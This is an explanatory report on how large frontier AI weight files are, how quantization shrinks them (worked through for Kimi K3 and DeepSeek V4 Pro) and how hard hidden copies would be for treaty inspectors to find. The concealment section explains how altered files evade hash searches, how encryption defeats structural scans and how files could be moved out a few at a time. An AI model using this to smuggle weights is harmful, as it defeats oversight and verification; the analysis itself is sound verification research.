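# How large frontier AI model weights are, how far they can be compressed, and how easily they can be hidden

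## What a weight file is and what makes an item easy to hide

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on enormous amounts of text, measures the error in each output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Together, the parameters are called the model's weights, and they are stored in a weight file, which is usually a set of numbered files in one folder. Anyone with the weight file, suitable hardware and ordinary software can run the model. The software is mostly public, so the weights are the part worth guarding.

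Frontier companies, those with the most capable models, mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weight files anyone may download, and some of these are now very large. In October 2026, the French company Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The model has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). Open models let outsiders measure properties they can only guess at for closed models.

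### The size rule

Two numbers fix the size of a weight file: how many parameters it holds, and how many bits store each one. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte. So, as Raschka puts it in *LLM Memory Calculator*:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A weight file with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 10^12 × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). The same calculation gives the file size in the other common cases.

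| Bits per parameter | Usual names | What the bits hold | One trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | FP32 | a number with about seven significant digits | 4 TB |
| 16 | BF16, FP16 | the same kind of number with two or three digits | 2 TB |
| 8 | FP8, INT8 | one of at most 256 values | 1 TB |
| 4 | FP4, INT4 | one of at most 16 values | 0.5 TB |

INT stands for integer, a whole number. FP stands for floating point, which is scientific notation in binary. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes a floating-point number as one bit for the sign, some bits for the exponent (how large the number is) and some for the mantissa (its digits). BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits and differ only in how they divide them between exponent and mantissa. BF16 gives more bits to the exponent and fewer to the mantissa, so it covers a wider range of values with less precision.

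The usual 4-bit format, FP4, can express only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To cover a wider range, engineers let a group of neighbouring parameters share a multiplier, so that the same few values can represent large numbers in one group and tiny ones in the next. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (2023), written with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, made one version of this method an open standard. Its 4-bit format, MXFP4, gives each block of 32 values one 8-bit multiplier, according to the table of formats in *Microscaling Data Formats* (2023). Thirty-two 4-bit values plus the multiplier take 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per parameter. A "4-bit" file of a trillion parameters in this format is therefore about 531 gigabytes (GB) instead of 500.

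Real files are somewhat larger still. Lee, Lee and Alistarh report in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters and a packed 4-bit file of about 595 GB, which works out to 4.76 bits per parameter. According to Raschka, the simple rule leaves out the shared multipliers, padding, and any parts of the model that the developer keeps at higher precision. A 4-bit file can therefore be about a fifth larger than the rule predicts, so measured bits per parameter is the better figure to quote for an actual model. It is also a natural measure of compression, because quantization lowers it without changing the parameter count. Quantization means rounding parameters to a small set of values so that each takes fewer bits to store.

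The rule also works in reverse, so a file's size and number format give its parameter count. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, a documentation page for a widely used training library, gives the example of a 42.1 GB file with 4 bytes per parameter, which must belong to a model of about 11 billion parameters. Someone who knows the file's size but not its number format learns much less, because one terabyte could hold half a trillion parameters at 16 bits each or two trillion at 4 bits.

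Some programs report file sizes in gibibytes (GiB) of 2^30 bytes instead of gigabytes (GB) of 10^9 bytes, which makes a file look smaller. Raschka lists the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model as 14.90 GiB, which equals the 16 GB that the rule gives. Likewise, a program can show a complete 2 TB weight file as 1.82 "terabytes".

### Why a mixture-of-experts model must store every parameter

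Model descriptions often give two parameter counts, total and "active", and the size of the file depends on the total. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. The counts differ because the model uses a design called mixture of experts, which Lee and colleagues describe as the dominant way of scaling up large models.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through the same blocks of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks, called experts, at many of its layers. A small component called the router computes a score for each expert, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs weighted by those scores. In Raschka's example, there are eight experts, each the size of one dense block of P parameters, so the model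 stores 8P expert parameters. If the router picks two experts per token, each token uses only 2P of them.

So the design reduces computation but not storage. The router chooses experts separately for each token, even within a sentence, so all of them have to be available. Raschka points out that experts do not necessarily specialize in neat subjects such as math or grammar, so someone copying a model could not expect to take only the parts that handle chemistry. The open-weight models that Lee and colleagues survey range from about 750 billion to 2.8 trillion total parameters, with 32 to 104 billion active. The largest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). At 16 bits per parameter, the active parameters of Mistral Large 4 would take up 104 GB, but the full file takes up 2.1 TB.

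Experts can be made smaller without removing any of them. Lee and colleagues set four of every eight expert weights in Kimi-K2.5 to zero and stored the rest in a 4-bit format. The compressed model kept 96.09% of the original's average accuracy over six tests. The loss varied by test, and the score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 94.39 to 88.70.

### Why a training checkpoint is larger than the finished weights

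Training a large model takes a long time and uses many machines, some of which fail along the way. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume. A checkpoint contains the current weights and bookkeeping data several times their size.

Most of the extra belongs to the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to nudge each parameter. The usual choice is Adam. For every parameter, Adam keeps two running averages. If g is the latest gradient (the direction and strength of the push that the newest batch of text gives to that parameter), then, with the common settings that Zhang, Song and colleagues use in *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026), the averages change at each step as follows:

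m becomes 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v becomes 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

Leaving aside some small corrections, the parameter then moves by an amount proportional to m ÷ √v. It takes a long step when recent pushes agree, because m is then large relative to √v, and barely moves when they cancel out. Both averages depend on the training history, so if a checkpoint omits them, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates, as Sun, Huang and colleagues explain in *LLMTailor* (2025). *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer's data as essential to any checkpoint.

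The bytes add up quickly. In the common arrangement, the network computes with 16-bit weights while the optimizer keeps its own 32-bit master copy, for numerical stability, along with the two averages at 32 bits each. For one trillion parameters that makes:

- 2 TB for the 16-bit weights
- 4 TB for the 32-bit master copy
- 4 TB for the first running average
- 4 TB for the second

The total is 14 TB, seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Sun and colleagues give that multiple as the minimum, but it depends on the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues train with 32-bit weights and no separate copy, so their checkpoints are three times the size of the weights. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one average instead of two. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) used Muon for some parameters and a variant of Adam for the rest, and the optimizer's data was still by far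 the largest part of the checkpoint.

Checkpoints can also be compressed, but rounding is risky. Adam divides by √v, so a tiny rounding error in a small v can change the next step considerably. When Zhang and colleagues applied a plain 8-bit format to the averages of one million parameters, the next update shifted by more than 1% of a standard step for 2,469 of them, and by 12.9% in the worst case. Their own method tests each parameter, stores its averages exactly if rounding would cause too large an error, and still shrinks the averages by about 70% overall. At that rate, the 8 TB of averages above would shrink to about 2.4 TB. But the largest model they tested had 125 million parameters, so applying this saving to a trillion-parameter model is a guess.

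For someone hiding a model, the checkpoint probably matters less than the smaller file of finished weights. A developer needs the checkpoint to resume an interrupted run exactly where it stopped. A person with only the finished weights can run the model straight away, and can also train it further by starting the averages again from zero, as users of open-weight models routinely do.

### Why it matters whether a copy can be hidden

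Suppose two governments agree not to share the weights of certain models with anyone else, or agree to delete them. Each will want to verify that the other keeps its promise. An inspector who watches an engineer erase a drive learns only that this drive is empty, but the promise covers every copy. To check the promise itself, the inspector needs some chance of finding a copy that the engineer did not mention.

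Better technology for examining models does not help inspectors find hidden copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a sealed area of a computer chip could confirm that two models are the same without revealing their weights to the inspector. This would be useful for a model that its owner hands over for the test, but not for a copy on a drive in a desk drawer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that a verification regime is only as robust as the weakest of its tasks, and that some checks would miss AI systems running out of public view, for example in disinformation farms or cyber attacks. If undeclared copies are the weak point, checking the declared ones more rigorously does little to strengthen the regime.

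Such a promise can have value even if inspectors cannot find every copy. Even a moderate chance of exposure may deter cheating when the penalty is heavy. Hidden items are also discovered because somebody talks or the owner starts using them. Concealability, meaning how hard an item is to find for someone who looks for it, is therefore a matter of degree.

### Five questions for judging any controlled item

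Governments have long restricted who may hold certain metals, microbes and documents, and some of these are far easier to hide than others. How easy an item is to hide depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

1. How big and heavy is it? A wedding ring fits in the lining of a coat and a piano does not. The size that counts is the size as carried, with whatever container or shielding the item needs. For a weight file, that means the drive it sits on.

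2. What physical signature does it have? A signature is anything that an instrument can detect from outside, such as radiation, heat or metal. A steel knife sets off the gate at the airport and a ceramic one may pass through. The signature also has to differ from that of the innocent objects nearby. An X-ray machine will show a portable drive perfectly well, and the picture is the same whether the drive holds a frontier model or somebody's holiday films.

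3. Can someone copy it? A stolen bicycle leaves an empty rack, but a guest who photographs a recipe leaves the card in its box. Inspectors of physical goods rely heavily on counting, by comparing what ought to be in the store with what is there. Copying defeats the count, because nothing goes missing. It also spoils recovery, since getting the recipe card back does not get the recipe back.

4. How much of it does a user need? One key opens a house, and one brick does not build one. Where the useful amount is large, a thief has to take a lot at once or come back many times, and each trip is another chance to get caught. For nuclear material the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works with a threshold of this kind, the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. With weights the threshold is an odd one: a user needs practically the whole file, but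 a single copy will do, and it can supply any number of further users.

5. What large equipment or supplies does it take to make or use it? A vinyl record slides behind a bookcase, but playing it takes a turntable and loudspeakers, and then the neighbours can hear. Making and using deserve separate answers. Whoever steals a finished model skips the training, and with it the data centre that training requires. Running the model is another matter. Lee and colleagues note that serving a large mixture-of-experts model typically means holding all its experts in fast memory at once, which for the 595 GB of Kimi-K2.5 takes a server with several AI chips. Serving many users takes many such servers, with the electricity and cooling to match. When an item is nearly impossible to find in storage, an inspector may do better to look for the machinery.

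## Kimi K3: a model of 2.8 trillion parameters counted byte by byte

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face eleven days later. *Kimi K3, previewed* (hfviewer, 2026) gives the announced release time as midnight UTC at the start of 27 July. It was still 26 July in the Americas, so sources may give either date. The download is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot published a detailed technical report with the weights (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

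Willison points out that the licence requires large hosting businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. But anyone may download the files and measure them, and Moonshot has published enough of the model's dimensions for an outsider to account for almost every byte.

### From 1.4 TB to 1.56 TB

Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 values shares a multiplier. At exactly 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1.40 TB.

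The multipliers add to that. The Open Compute Project's specification includes a procedure for choosing them. The software finds the largest number in the block, ignoring signs, and takes the largest power of two that does not exceed it. Dividing that power of two by 4 gives the multiplier. The software then divides every number in the block by the multiplier and rounds each result to the nearest value FP4 can express.

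Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.05. The largest power of two below it is 1/32, so the multiplier is 1/128, or about 0.0078. Three parameters from that block would come out as follows:

| Original | Divided by 1/128 | Stored as | Value when the model runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.0469 |
| 0.012 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 0.0117 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The largest parameter loses about 6% of its value because the largest value FP4 can represent is 6, and the smallest is rounded to zero. Since the multiplier is always a power of two, the file stores only its exponent, which fits in 8 bits. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the estimate to 1.49 TB.

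The remaining 70 GB or so come from the parts of K3 that Moonshot does not round to 4 bits. According to InferenceX's page on *Kimi K3*, the model's configuration file exempts several parts from rounding, including the attention layers, through which each token draws on earlier text, and the components that process images. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a modified version of the model by the AI company VESSL, comes with an inventory of all 249,694 tensors, the tables of numbers that make up the weight file. Only the 247,296 tensors that belong to the experts use 4 bits.

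It is possible to work out how much the experts hold. Each one consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster. K3 has 93 layers, and all but one of them contain 896 experts:

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33.0 million parameters per expert

33.0 million × 896 = 29.6 billion per layer

29.6 billion × 92 = 2.723 trillion in all

The number of tables is 3 × 896 × 92 = 247,296, which matches VESSL's count. The experts take up 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter, which leaves about 114 GB of the download for everything else. If everything else uses 16 bits per parameter, as NVIDIA (2026) confirms for the attention layers, those 114 GB hold about 57 billion parameters.

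The experts and the rest then add up to 2.78 trillion parameters. A published summary of the technical report, *Kimi K3*, gives the same figure, so the announcements rounded it up slightly to 2.8 trillion. The file averages 4.49 bits per parameter if the count is 2.78 trillion, and 4.46 if it is 2.8 trillion.

The other published dimensions give the following breakdown, with attention as the remainder:

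| Part of the model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, of which each token uses 16 per layer | 2,723 billion | 4.25 | 1,446 GB |
| Attention | about 36 billion | 16 | 72 GB |
| Shared experts, which every token uses | 12.2 billion | 16 | 24 GB |
| Routers, and the tables that lead into and out of the experts | 5.3 billion | 16 | 11 GB |
| Vocabulary tables, for turning tokens into numbers and back | 2.3 billion | 16 | 5 GB |
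| Dense block of the first layer, and image encoder | 1.1 billion | 16 | 2 GB |
| Whole file | 2,780 billion | 4.49 | 1,560 GB |

So the 16-bit parts hold 2% of the parameters and take up 7% of the file.

### Checking the count against the list of files

A listing on Hugging Face shows 118 files. Nearly all the bytes are in 96 numbered weight files, and the other 22 are small text files and programs. The first weight file is 2.34 GB. Most of the rest are 17 GB, but every fourth file (numbers 4, 8, 12 and so on) is 16.6 GB.

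This pattern makes sense if each of these files holds one layer. The first file is small because the first layer is the only layer without the 896 experts. K3 also uses two kinds of attention, and the configuration file assigns the second kind to layers 4, 8, 12 and so on. The files for those layers are slightly smaller, so the second kind evidently has fewer parameters.

The listing can also be used to check the figure of 36 billion attention parameters. Based on its dimensions, the dense block in the first layer should take up 1.45 GB, which leaves 0.89 GB of that layer's file for attention. The second kind of attention takes up about 0.4 GB less per layer. With 69 layers of the first kind and 24 of the second, the total is between 36 and 37 billion parameters, close to the remainder in the table.

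The match also shows that the 1.56 TB are decimal terabytes, so the weights fit on a drive sold as 2 TB with room to spare. The experts in an ordinary layer should take up 15.7 GB, and attention and the other 16-bit parts bring that to 17.0 GB. A program that counted in gibibytes would show the same file as 15.8 GiB.

### Why there is no 5.6 TB version to download

At 16 bits per parameter, K3 would take up 5.6 TB, but Moonshot does not offer it in that form. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, the company used quantization-aware training, starting with the stage where it trained the model on examples of good answers.

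In this kind of training, the software rounds the weights to 4-bit values every time it runs the model. It measures the rounded model's error and applies the corrections to a more precise copy of the weights. Over many steps, the weights shift to values where rounding adds little error. The developer then releases only the rounded weights.

Moonshot had already used this kind of training on an earlier model, Kimi K2.6. That model's 4-bit file is about 594 GB, compared with roughly 2 TB at 16 bits, according to the technology site All Things How. Anyone who copies the released version of such a model gets a file that the developer has already shrunk to between a quarter and a third of its 16-bit size.

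That leaves less room for others to compress the model further. In August 2026 NVIDIA published a version of K3 for its own chips, with the experts in a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and the attention layers cut from 16 bits to 8. The download is still about 1.6 TB. NVFP4 has a multiplier for every 16 values instead of every 32, which raises the experts to 4.5 bits per parameter and adds about 85 GB, while the smaller attention layers save only about 36 GB.

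VESSL instead used fewer multipliers, one for every 128 values. That should save roughly 40 to 60 GB, depending on how many bits each multiplier takes. This version scored 92.9% on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, about one question below the 93.5% that Moonshot reports.

Rounding the 57 billion 16-bit parameters to 4 bits as well would save about 84 GB, or 5% of the file. Making K3 much smaller requires storing the experts in fewer than 4 bits per parameter. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, an experimental version by an independent developer on Hugging Face, uses about 2.5. By the size rule, the experts would then take up 0.85 TB and the whole model just under 1 TB, if the other parts are unchanged. The difficulty with using so few bits is the loss of accuracy, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model, is a better case for judging that loss.

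### How easy a file like this is to hide

K3 is public, so nobody needs to hide it, but a closed model of the same size would pose the same problem for an inspector. The five questions are therefore worth asking about K3.

The file fits on one pocket-sized drive that has no signature of its own, and nobody knows how many copies exist. Hugging Face lists 1,893 downloads in a month for NVIDIA's version alone, though some may be repeated or partial.

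The modified versions are also harder to find. A common way to search computers for a forbidden file is by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes completely if even one byte changes. NVIDIA's and VESSL's versions behave almost exactly like the original, but their files have different hashes, so an inspector who searched a data centre for the hashes of Moonshot's files would miss both. Software that recognizes the general structure of a weight file would do better, but encrypting the drive would defeat that too.

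The release is split into 96 files, each small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. A user needs every one of the 17 GB files, because without one the model lacks a whole layer and ordinary software will not load it. A thief could still move the files separately, and at one or two a day would have the full model in a couple of months. Large equipment is needed only to run the model.

### Weight files since 2019

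K3 has almost 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which brought OpenAI wide attention in 2019. The weight file has grown by a much smaller factor, because developers now use fewer bits per parameter.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Weight file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 32 | 6 GB |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 16 | 350 GB |
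| GShard (Google) | 2020 | over 600 billion | 16 (assumed) | over 1.2 TB |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 8 | about 0.7 TB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 8 | about 1.0 TB |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 4.76 | 595 GB (measured) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 4.49 | 1.56 TB (measured) |

The sizes without a note were calculated with the size rule, so the real files may be a few percent larger. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. The parameter counts for GShard and Kimi K2 come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives K2's count as a round trillion. The 8-bit figure for K2 comes from the label on its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base*. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) gives the date of K2.5.

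From GPT-2 to K3, the number of parameters grew nearly 1,900-fold, but the file grew only about 260-fold because storage per parameter fell from 32 bits to about 4.5. Between K2 and K2.5, the file shrank by more than 40% while the number of parameters stayed about the same. K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2, but its file is only one and a half times as large. Forecasts of file size based on parameter counts alone will therefore be too high, at least while developers can still reduce the number of bits per parameter. There is little room for reduction below 4 bits, so file size should now follow parameter count more closely.

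GShard, a translation system from 2020, had nearly as many parameters as DeepSeek V3 had four years later. Mixture-of-experts models can be very large without being very capable, so a large weight file is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

Moonshot says in its announcement of *Kimi K3* that the model was the first open one to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the preceding twelve months. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, most open models still had around one trillion. Mistral Large 4, although newer, has well under half as many parameters as K3. A less prominent developer may have released a larger model since July, so K3 can be called the largest open model only as of its release.

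### Closed models

Moonshot concedes in the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3*, that the model trails two closed ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models could be larger, but better data or longer training could also explain the gap. Direct evidence on the size of closed models is thin and comes in three grades.

Company statements are the best evidence of the size of models whose weights are unpublished, but there are few. OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 but withheld GPT-4's in its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from his company xAI, used a model of 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. An owner's remark about a future product is much weaker evidence than a file anyone can measure, but it shows what size a frontier company considered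 practical.

Independent estimates start from how fast a model answers and what it costs. To produce a token for one user, a server has to read every active parameter from memory, which gives an upper limit:

bytes of active parameters ≤ bytes the server can read per second ÷ tokens per second

If a server can read 38 TB per second and produces 100 tokens per second, the active parameters can take up at most 380 GB. Some systems predict several tokens ahead and check them together, which raises the limit. In December 2024, the research institute Epoch AI used evidence of this kind to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and warned that both figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

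This method has a serious weakness for estimating the size of a weight file, because speed depends on the active parameters while the file holds all the parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 20 total parameters for every active one, K3 has 27, and Kimi K2 has 32. A closed model with 100 billion active parameters would have 2 trillion in total at Mistral Large 4's ratio and 3.2 trillion at Kimi K2's, but only 100 billion if it were dense. Outsiders usually do not know the ratio, so even a good estimate of the active parameters leaves the file size very uncertain.

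According to the best-known rumour about model size, from mid-2023, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 3.6 TB at 16 bits. The rumour came from unnamed sources and OpenAI did not confirm it, but many people have since repeated the number as if it were established.

A range for the closed frontier models of 2026 therefore has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that they have between 1 and 6 trillion parameters and that their owners store them in anything from 4.5 to 16 bits:

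| Parameters | At 4.5 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion | 0.56 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
| 3 trillion | 1.7 TB | 3 TB | 6 TB |
| 6 trillion | 3.4 TB | 6 TB | 12 TB |

The lower end assumes that the best closed models are at least as large as the trillion-parameter open models they outperform, which could be wrong if they are trained well enough. The upper end assumes that Musk's figure for Grok 5 is typical of the largest models. The left and middle columns seem more likely for the copies that serve customers, because fewer bits mean fewer chips per user, and the right-hand column for copies that researchers keep for further training. On these assumptions, a closed frontier model in service probably takes up between about 0.6 and 6 TB. Even a model with 10 trillion parameters would fall within that range at 4.5 bits, taking up 5.6 TB, the same as K3 at 16 bits.

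## DeepSeek V4 Pro at eight, four and two bits per parameter

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026 and the finished version in August. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The licence lets anyone modify the weights and share the result, so people can download V4 Pro in different sizes, the largest almost five times as big as the smallest.

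The largest is the base model, the network after its main training on text but before DeepSeek taught it to follow instructions and reason through problems. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists its format as mostly 8-bit. longform.social's *DeepSeek V4 GGUF Status* estimates the file at about 1.6 TB, which matches the size rule.

The released model stores its expert parameters in 4 bits each and most others in 8. It was 865 GB in April (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*) and 893 GB by August (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*).

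The extra 28 GB very probably come from DSpark, a module that speeds up answers by guessing several tokens ahead. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, which reproduces DeepSeek's description, says the August version has the same structure as the preview plus this module. At 4.25 bits per parameter, 28 GB holds about 53 billion parameters. This is close to the increase in NVIDIA's count, which is 1.65 trillion parameters for the August version, 50 billion more than in April.

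People outside DeepSeek have compressed the model further. Since about May 2026, antirez's collection of compressed DeepSeek models, *deepseek-v4-gguf*, has included a 465 GB 2-bit version. 6block's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF* contains five more versions, the smallest of which is 337 GB.

| Version | Bits per parameter | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | about 8 | about 1.6 TB (estimate) |
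| Released model, April | 4.3 | 865 GB |
| Released model, August | 4.3 | 893 GB |
| 6block, 3-bit | 3.15 | 620 GB |
| antirez, 2-bit | 2.3 | 465 GB |
| 6block, smallest | 1.72 | 337 GB |

### Rounding eight numbers to four bits

Suppose a group of eight parameters has to go from 16 bits each to 4. A simple grid for this is the whole numbers from −7 to 7, which leaves one of the 16 available codes unused. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, uses a whole-number format of this kind with groups of 32, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026).

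The software finds the largest number in the group, ignoring signs, and divides it by 7 to get the shared scale. If the largest number is 0.21, the scale is 0.03. The software then divides every number in the group by the scale, rounds each result to the nearest whole number, and stores the rounded numbers with the scale. To run the model, it multiplies each stored whole number by the scale.

| Original | Divided by 0.03 | Stored | Restored | Error |
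| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.210 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| −0.080 | −2.67 | −3 | −0.09 | −0.010 |
| 0.034 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.03 | −0.004 |
| −0.130 | −4.33 | −4 | −0.12 | +0.010 |
| 0.097 | 3.23 | 3 | 0.09 | −0.007 |
| 0.012 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.012 |
| −0.055 | −1.83 | −2 | −0.06 | −0.005 |
| 0.160 | 5.33 | 5 | 0.15 | −0.010 |

The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 0.0082 here. The same calculation on the original parameters gives 0.116, so the typical error is about 7% of the size of the typical parameter.

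The eight whole numbers take up 32 bits and their shared scale another 16, for an average of 6 bits per parameter. The scale accounts for 2 of those 6 bits. Sharing it among 32 numbers reduces that to half a bit, and the average drops to 4.5 bits.

Repeating the exercise with finer and coarser grids shows how quickly the error grows:

| Bits | Whole numbers available | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
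| 8 | −127 to 127 | 0.4% |
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 7% |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 52% |

At 2 bits, five of the eight numbers become zero and the other three all become 0.21 or −0.21.

More sophisticated grids reduce the error somewhat. The 2.5-bit version of Kimi K3, for example, adapts the spacing of its grid to each group of parameters. Its Hugging Face page lists a typical error of 45% for the parts stored in 2 bits, 18% for those in 3 bits and 4% for those in 4 bits. The 4% figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because K3's experts were already in 4 bits before the conversion.

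A network can tolerate errors of several percent because every number it computes is a sum of thousands of products. Some errors push the sum up and others push it down, so they partly cancel. Errors of 50% leave a much larger error in the sum, which then passes through dozens more layers.

### Why some parts keep more bits

A single unusually large parameter, or outlier, can make the rest of its group much less accurate. If the first number in the example were 2.1 instead of 0.21, the scale would rise to 0.3, and six of the other seven numbers would round to zero. Smaller groups limit the damage because each outlier affects fewer parameters. Another remedy is to leave the parts of the model with many outliers in a finer format.

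*Transforms for LLM Quantization* compares three large models that their developers released in 4 bits: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's model. All three use 4 bits for the experts, which have few outliers and take up most of the memory. The paper lists the exceptions for two of the models, and they are the same four parts: attention, the router, the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the final table that turns numbers back into tokens.

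V4 Pro's dimensions show why such exemptions are worth having. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers with 384 experts in each, and the router picks six experts per layer for every token. Each expert has three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters. That gives:

66 million × 384 × 61 = 1.55 trillion parameters in all the experts

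66 million × 6 × 61 = 24 billion parameters in the experts that one token uses

About half of the 49 billion parameters that each token uses lie outside those experts, in parts of the model that hold only about 2% of its parameters. An error in an attention layer affects every token, while an error in one expert affects only the few tokens that pass through it.

The router needs precision for a different reason. A tiny error in its scores can swap the sixth-ranked expert for the seventh, which sends the token through different parameters. 6block therefore stores the router at 32 bits per parameter even in its smallest version. It keeps attention at 8 bits and the token tables at about 6.

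This caution takes up little space. In the 4-bit file that 6block started from, the experts account for 96.4% of the bytes, so halving everything else, about 31 GB, would shrink the file by less than 2%.

According to its name, antirez's file uses a similar mix of precisions. Attention, the shared experts and the output table use 8 bits per parameter. In each of the other experts, two of the three tables use 2.06 bits per parameter and the third uses 2.63, an average of 2.25. These experts should then take up 435 GB, and the 8-bit parts account for the remaining 30 GB.

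### Rounding during training and rounding afterwards

DeepSeek used quantization-aware training on the released model, as Moonshot did for K3. In this method, the network runs on rounded weights during training, while updates are applied to a more precise master copy. DeepSeek's report describes the procedure in more detail than Moonshot's model card does.

DeepSeek's master copy stores each expert parameter in 32 bits. The software rounds these values to 4 bits, then converts them to 8 bits before running the network. The second conversion doesn't change the values, because the 8-bit format can represent every rounded value exactly as long as the multipliers of neighbouring blocks do not differ too much. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition. It converts the values to 8 bits only so that it can reuse its existing 8-bit training software.

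Training corrects each parameter by calculating how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly, but with rounding a slight move usually has no effect. With a scale of 0.03, a master value of 0.044 rounds to 0.03, and so does 0.043 or 0.042. If the calculation included the rounding, almost every correction would be zero and training would stop. The software therefore calculates the correction as if there were no rounding and applies it to the master value, where small changes add up. After a few steps 0.044 may become 0.046, which rounds to 0.06, and from then on the rest of the network adjusts to the new value.

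DeepSeek also uses actual 4-bit weights when the model generates answers for reinforcement learning, which trains it to favour the good ones. The model therefore behaves in training exactly as it will for customers.

Rounding after training takes much less computation because it involves no further training. The software can choose the grid and which parameters to store most accurately, but the rest of the network cannot adapt. 6block made those choices by running 476 kilobytes of English and Chinese text through the model and recording which parameters most influenced the results. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* describes another approach, transforming the numbers before rounding to spread outliers over their neighbours. The developer of the 2.5-bit K3 used no sample text, and the conversion takes 35 to 40 minutes on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips.

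Anyone who has the weights can round them in an afternoon on a rented server, but training the network to compensate for the rounding errors requires training data and far more computing power. A thief would normally be limited to rounding.

Rounding is also irreversible. 6block calculated that saving the released model in an ordinary 8-bit format would nearly double the file, to 1.67 TB, without improving the model, because the extra bits cannot restore the precision DeepSeek discarded when it rounded the weights. Getting the more precise weights would require DeepSeek's master copy.

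### Why lossless compression saves much less

Lossless compression, such as zip, lets the original file be recovered exactly. It gives short codes to common patterns and long codes to rare ones, so it can only remove repetition, and weights contain little of that.

The limited repetition in the weights is mostly in the exponents. A 16-bit BF16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Most parameters in a network are of similar size, so the same few exponents recur. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Hariri and colleagues, 2025) found that the eight exponent bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. The sign and the digits look almost random and hardly compress. Each number can therefore be stored in roughly 11 bits instead of 16, a saving of about 30%.

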